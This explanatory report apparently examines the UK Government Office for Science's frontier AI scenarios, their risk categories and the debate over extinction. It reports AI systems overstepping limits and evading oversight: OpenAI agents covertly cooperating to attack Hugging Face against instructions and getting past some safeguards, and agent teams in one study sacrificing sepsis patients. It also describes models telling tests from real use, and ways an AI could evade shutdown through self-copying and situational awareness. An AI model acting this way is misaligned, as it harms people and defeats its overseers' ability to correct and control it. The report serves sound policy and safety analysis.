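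Access is open partly because disrupted supply chains have left the large laboratories short of chips. Open-source developers concentrated on methods that need less compute, helped by well-known researchers who had left the laboratories because they disliked the concentration of power. Safety was manageable before the new agents, which have few safeguards. Attacks on infrastructure become more frequent and severe, and by 2030 intelligence services are learning of terrorist groups that want to use the agents to develop biological weapons.

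Use scores only 2 because few people benefit at first. Start-ups with skilled staff and a willingness to take risks overtake older companies, and academics make a series of rapid discoveries, but the attacks turn much of the public against AI. International tension, which caused the chip shortage, gets worse as countries use the agents against one another. By then they find it very hard to agree on a response.

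Agents that plan and use tools arrived sooner than in this scenario, and the best came from the large laboratories. The "Wild West" scenario was more accurate about ownership, because in it authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models and people in the UK use them.

### Why the scenarios leave out new policies

GO-Science left new UK government action out of the scenarios so that officials could use them to test policies. If a scenario already assumed that a new law had worked, officials could not use it to find out whether they needed the law. Instead, they can test the same proposal in all five scenarios and see where it fails.

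For example, a rule requiring developers to report when they train very large models might work in the "knife edge" scenario, where one company needs vast amounts of compute to build its system. It would do much less in "Unpredictable advanced AI", where the dangerous agents need little compute and their makers may live abroad. A government that adopted the rule would therefore need another measure for open models.

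The scenarios are also gloomy by design. Most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action, so GO-Science left out any largely favourable scenario. The five scenarios are therefore not evidence that AI is likely to turn out badly. GO-Science did not estimate how likely each one was, and it admitted in the 2024 scenarios report that it was "implausible" to imagine the government doing nothing until 2030. Policymakers can use the scenarios to find weaknesses in a policy, but they would need further work on its effects to estimate how much difference it would make.

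### What changed in 2026

When GO-Science revised the scenarios in June 2026, it kept the method and decided that its uncertainties still covered the main questions. But it rewrote all the evidence and scenarios, and several of the changes amount to corrections.

GO-Science made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from use, which it renamed adoption. The 2026 scenarios report explains that the old version mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. In the new "Augmented Growth" scenario, adoption scores 4 but displacement only 2, because AI mostly helps people do their jobs. In "Transformation Economy", which replaced "AI disrupts the workforce", adoption scores 5 and displacement 4. GO-Science had given the older scenario only 3 for use, but now accepts that job losses on that scale would require many more firms to adopt AI.

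The 2026 version moved shortages of chips and data from the access uncertainty to the capability uncertainty. The 2023 access axis had paired open access with plentiful supplies, but the scenario "Unpredictable advanced AI" combined open access with a chip shortage, so it did not fit the axis. In the 2026 scenario "Open Frontier", a revised "Wild West", scarce compute pushes businesses towards open models because they are cheaper to run.

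GO-Science renamed the "safety" axis "security" and described this as a clearer title, but it also changed what the axis covers. It moved malicious use there from "level of use", alongside alignment and control. That is an improvement, since how well safeguards stop criminals is a different question from how many people use AI. However, the old axis also covered biased decisions and whose values a model reflects, while the new one is about malfunctions, human control and malicious use. Officials who rely on it could easily overlook a system that does what its operator wants but treats people unfairly.

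GO-Science added "Augmented Growth", a more favourable scenario than those in the first set, to give a more balanced picture, in effect conceding that the original set was too negative for some purposes. In this scenario, AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved, unemployment is stable and the economy booms. This good outcome depends partly on safety standards agreed by allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, to which the UK belongs. The UK probably could not join such an agreement without the kind of government action that the scenarios are supposed to leave out, which seems to strengthen the experts' original view that a good future would need such action.

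The lowest level of AI capability in the scenarios rose as well. In "AI disappoints", systems still struggled with complex tasks in 2030 and usually needed close supervision. In its successor, "Slow Burn", AI systems write nearly all code and outperform experts in areas where a computer can check the answers. GO-Science now thinks that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if progress slows. At the highest level, the 2024 scenarios report treated runaway self-improvement as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030. In 2026, rapid improvement through automated AI research became part of a main scenario, "Take-Off".

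GO-Science merged two earlier scenarios, "Unpredictable advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a knife edge", into "Take-Off" because it thought they overlapped. Both involved systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, but they differed in who controlled them. In "Take-Off", the large developers stay in charge, and notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. In "Transformation Economy", open models are about 18 months behind. "Open Frontier" has the most open access but the lowest capability score. GO-Science therefore no longer has a scenario in which the most capable AI is also open to everyone, although measurements now put open models only a few months behind.

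## The risks, and the dispute over human extinction

GO-Science's scenarios describe how harm might arise in particular futures. "Future risks of frontier AI" also lists eight categories of harm, based on risks that were already evident in 2023. The table matches each category with the closest of DSIT's three headings. The matches are approximate because GO-Science did not use those headings.

| GO-Science's category | Closest DSIT heading | Fit |
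|---|---|---|
| New capabilities for a malicious actor | Misuse | Good |
| Misapplication by someone who means no harm | Societal harms | Poor |
| Poor performance at a model's intended task, such as biased decisions | Societal harms | Good |
| Unintended outcomes when AI systems interact | Loss of control | Poor |
| Effects on society, politics and the economy | Societal harms | Good |
| Loss of human control over an autonomous model, which then does harm | Loss of control | Good |
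| Overreliance that people cannot later undo | Loss of control | Partial |
| Public concern that prevents some of AI's benefits | None | Poor |

Misapplication fits badly under "misuse" because DSIT reserved that term for bad actors, such as criminals and terrorists. A clinic that lets a general chatbot set drug doses intends no harm, but it could still harm its patients.

Interactions between AI systems are also hard to categorise. Several systems can produce a bad result together even if each one does what its operator wants, so nobody has lost control of any of them. DSIT mentioned AI systems working together mainly as a way to improve the models' performance.

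Overreliance belongs under two headings. The UK government's discussion paper treats the gradual handover of decisions to AI as one route to loss of control, but a person who trusts bad medical advice from a chatbot suffers a more ordinary harm. The last category covers benefits that people miss out on. DSIT had a similar worry that trust in the technology could be permanently lost. It called this the "overarching risk" and did not put it under any of the three headings.

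### Whether work on today's harms prepares for later ones

GO-Science expected future risks to include "more acute versions" of existing ones. It therefore argued that investing in safeguards against today's harms would probably help prepare for some later ones, because developers and governments would learn what works. It added that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear, near-term ones would be inefficient.

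For example, developers try to reduce bias by choosing training data more carefully, fine-tuning models and testing the results. DSIT pointed out that a biased model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, which makes bias a kind of alignment problem. A company that learns how to make a model treat job applicants fairly also learns how to make a model do what people want.

But the word "some" is important, because a safeguard that works on one model may fail when the model becomes more capable or people use it differently. Teams of AI agents, which were barely practical in 2023, are now a test of this.

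*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which requirement to miss.

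The teams, each with a project manager and eight coders, tended to sacrifice the patients. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. Teams less often tested the finished software as a whole, less often noticed that it would harm patients, and less often tried to fix it when they did. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap across the five models. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, because each coder finished its own part and nobody made sure the whole was safe.

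More capable models did not reliably show more or less of the problem. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently.

These results support GO-Science's argument only in part. Developers had trained each model to behave well, and that training did not fully carry over to teams. But Srinivasan and colleagues got the most reliable improvement from a remedy that human organisations have long used: making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write down the safety requirements. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help.

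### Evidence on misuse and overreliance

According to the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work in a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign. Spies broke into computers long before AI, so this is a larger version of an old harm, as GO-Science had predicted. With AI, an attacker needs less skilled labour. The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company could study the campaign partly because the attackers were using its model.

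The risk from biological weapons is less certain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that anyone has received such help.

The best evidence on overreliance is about how much power people give to AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that let agents use outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly let agents transfer assets and make trades, whereas earlier ones had mostly let them read and analyse data. People were therefore giving agents more freedom in a critical sector, but they could still take it back, and GO-Science's category covers only reliance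 that people cannot undo.

DSIT said people might rely on AI too much, even when they know it makes mistakes, because they tend to trust automated advice, accept answers that fit what they already believe, and treat a machine that talks like a person as if it were one. In its 2026 scenarios report, GO-Science said some people had already come to harm after turning to AI for emotional support, and also warned about inaccurate medical guidance.

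### How AI could become an existential threat

Eleven of the 132 paragraphs in the 2023 paper are about existential risk, but they are the most contested. GO-Science assessed human extinction and the collapse of society together, although many people could survive a collapse.

In its summary, GO-Science said that to pose such a threat, AI systems would have to outpace the measures meant to contain them, gain control over critical systems, and avoid being switched off. Critical systems might include weapons or finance. The damage could be indirect, for example if an AI system's actions started a war. It could also be a side effect of pursuing some other goal, so the system would not need to be hostile to people.

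GO-Science described three pathways to catastrophe, drawing on work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, and Karl von Wendt and colleagues:

- **Misalignment:** a system that can improve itself and act in the physical world without supervision pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and prevents them from correcting it or switching it off.
- **Single point of failure:** one company gets so far ahead that its model controls several critical systems, or becomes the basis for other models that do. Poor safety, poor control or misuse then makes those systems fail in unexpected ways.
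- **Overreliance:** people gradually give AI control over critical systems that they do not fully understand, until they can no longer manage without it or contain its failures.

Only the misalignment pathway requires a system that resists being switched off. With overreliance, operators may have a working off switch but be afraid to use it, because hospitals, banks or power grids would stop too. Some of the danger can therefore come from decisions people make about much less capable systems.

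Experts told GO-Science that five capabilities could make an existential threat more likely: agency and autonomy, the ability to evade shutdown or oversight, cooperation with other highly capable AI systems, situational awareness, and self-improvement. A model could evade shutdown by copying itself to other computers, for example. Situational awareness is a model's ability to recognise its circumstances, such as whether it is in training or in real use. A model with this ability could behave well in training and differently afterwards, so that its developers miss the danger.

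Experts disagreed about whether these capabilities would arise only if someone designed them or could emerge unplanned. Regulators could ban companies from building a self-copying model, but a ban would work less well if the ability emerged as a by-product of training. No agreed tests existed for any of the five capabilities.

GO-Science listed technical measures that might help:

- make a model's decisions easier to understand
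- align it with human values and intentions, and measure how well this has worked
- limit the tools it can use
- install tripwires that detect unintended behaviour and shut it down
- prevent it from evading its limits, or make sure that people can switch it off

Experts disagreed about whether these measures would work, and particularly about whether anyone could build a reliable off switch for very capable systems. That depends partly on whether a model would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown. GO-Science also suggested that governments could require safety assessments and more transparency from developers, but expected these rules to achieve much less if only a few countries adopted them.

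### The case for concern

People who worry about extinction start from an unsolved technical problem. Developers cannot write a complex human goal directly into code, so they train a model on examples and ratings that only approximate what people want, and the model may learn a different goal. Many goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a capable system might try to reduce human control even if its goal sounds harmless.

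Competition makes this more dangerous. A company that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. A system that seems reliable could acquire a lot of power before anyone discovers what it has learned. People usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, but they couldn't learn from one that killed everybody. On this view, even a small chance of extinction justifies a large effort to prevent it.

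GO-Science's 2026 scenarios report adds some support. It says there is still no known way to make models reliably do what their operators intend, and that spending on AI capabilities may be more than 100 times spending on alignment research.

### The case for doubt

Many of the experts consulted in 2023 thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction and saw few plausible routes to disaster. A system would have to get past many separate obstacles. People can keep weapons off networks, deny a model access to important tools, and respond to warning signs. Killing every human would also be far harder than causing a terrible accident. And a model might never develop the goal of staying switched on, since a goal can be useful in theory without arising in training.

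Doubters also object that nobody can test claims about hypothetical systems. If a model behaves badly, worried experts can cite it as a warning, and if it behaves well, they can say it may be hiding its intentions. Surveys do not settle the matter, and GO-Science warned of the weaknesses of AI surveys, citing a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether half of AI researchers really see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone.

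People who worry about extinction have a good answer to the point about access, which is that people are already giving agents access because it is useful, as the interfaces for finance show. GO-Science also noted that some experts thought future models would probably be good at persuading users to carry out physical tasks for them. The objection about testing is harder to answer, but it also applies to confident reassurance, because nobody can test whether today's safeguards would hold against a system that does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait.

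### The case that extinction is a distraction

Other critics object to the attention that extinction gets, whatever its probability. GO-Science cited a 2023 article in *Scientific American* by Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". If officials, researchers and journalists spend their limited time on a disaster that may never happen, they have less for people whom biased or faulty systems are harming now, and whose problems they already know how to investigate.

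One reply is that the two kinds of work overlap, since better testing, more transparency and clear responsibility for failures would help with both. Another is that an unlikely event can still deserve attention if the loss would be large enough. Neither reply completely answers the objection, because kinds of work that overlap can still compete for attention.

There is some evidence that it does. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the second report to focus on frontier risks, partly because a new United Nations (UN) scientific panel would consider broader concerns. The panel then made loss of control the subject of its first thematic brief. The panel had an urgent reason, but the critics' prediction about where attention would go looks fairly accurate.

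### What the wording means

GO-Science's main claim about existential risk is that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat of this kind from future frontier AI if it was misaligned or inadequately controlled. This is a very weak claim, and it includes no date. Nobody can rule out most disasters that depend on technology not yet invented, so the claim would be true whether the chance were one in three or one in a million.

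The next sentence does concern likelihood, but its "very low likelihood" is hard to reconcile with the summary's "highly unlikely", which means 10% to 20% on the yardstick. GO-Science was reporting what "many experts" thought and may not have asked them for numbers, so the safest reading is that the experts considered the threat improbable and that nobody measured its probability.

The three conditions in the summary may also make the threat look less likely than it is, because each one seems to be a separate obstacle. The numbers in the following illustration are invented and do not come from GO-Science. Suppose that a future system has a 50% chance of meeting each condition. If the conditions are independent, the chance that it meets all three is:

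0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%

But one ability might be enough to meet all three conditions. A system that was extremely good at hacking could disable the safeguards, break into critical systems and copy itself to computers that its operators could not reach. If it has a 50% chance of acquiring that ability, and the ability guarantees that it meets all three conditions, the chance of meeting them all is 50%. On the yardstick, that moves the threat from "highly unlikely" to "a realistic possibility", although the chance of meeting each condition has not changed. Experts can therefore agree on the chance of meeting each condition but disagree about the outcome, because they have different views of how closely the conditions are connected.

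The Journal's headline in October 2023, "Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI", repeated the part of the judgement that does not indicate likelihood. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more specific in its February 2024 report on large language models, judging it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years and highly likely that they would not within ten. If the committee meant "highly likely" in the yardstick's sense, that still leaves a 10% to 20% chance that they would materialise within ten years.

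### The evidence since 2023

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". This is blunter than the 2023 wording and omits the reminder that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. GO-Science chose not to estimate the likelihood of its scenarios, so the new wording is not a higher estimate of the risk. Only one scenario, "Take-Off", includes an existential threat, as the most extreme result of an AI that has hidden its goals and gained control of critical systems.

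According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 report describes loss of control as possible if AI systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, but experts still disagree widely about how likely this is.

Two developments are relevant to the capabilities that GO-Science listed. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*.

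The first development makes good test results, one of the doubters' main sources of comfort, less reassuring. It does not show that the models are hiding dangerous goals, because a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way afterwards.

The break-in is stronger evidence for the worried side because it happened outside the laboratory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies three conditions that had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Two days later, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted in "unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, so the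 panel's paper, his speech and that report are not fully independent warnings, although dozens of other experts contributed to the panel's work and to the report.

The agents did not meet all of GO-Science's conditions for an existential threat. They got past some safeguards, but Hugging Face is not a weapons system or a power grid, and people stopped them. The panel saw ordinary cybersecurity failures as the immediate lesson and did not predict a severe loss of control. It also warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, which might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The incident therefore makes the early steps towards losing control more plausible, but provides much less evidence about whether a system could go on to cause human extinction.
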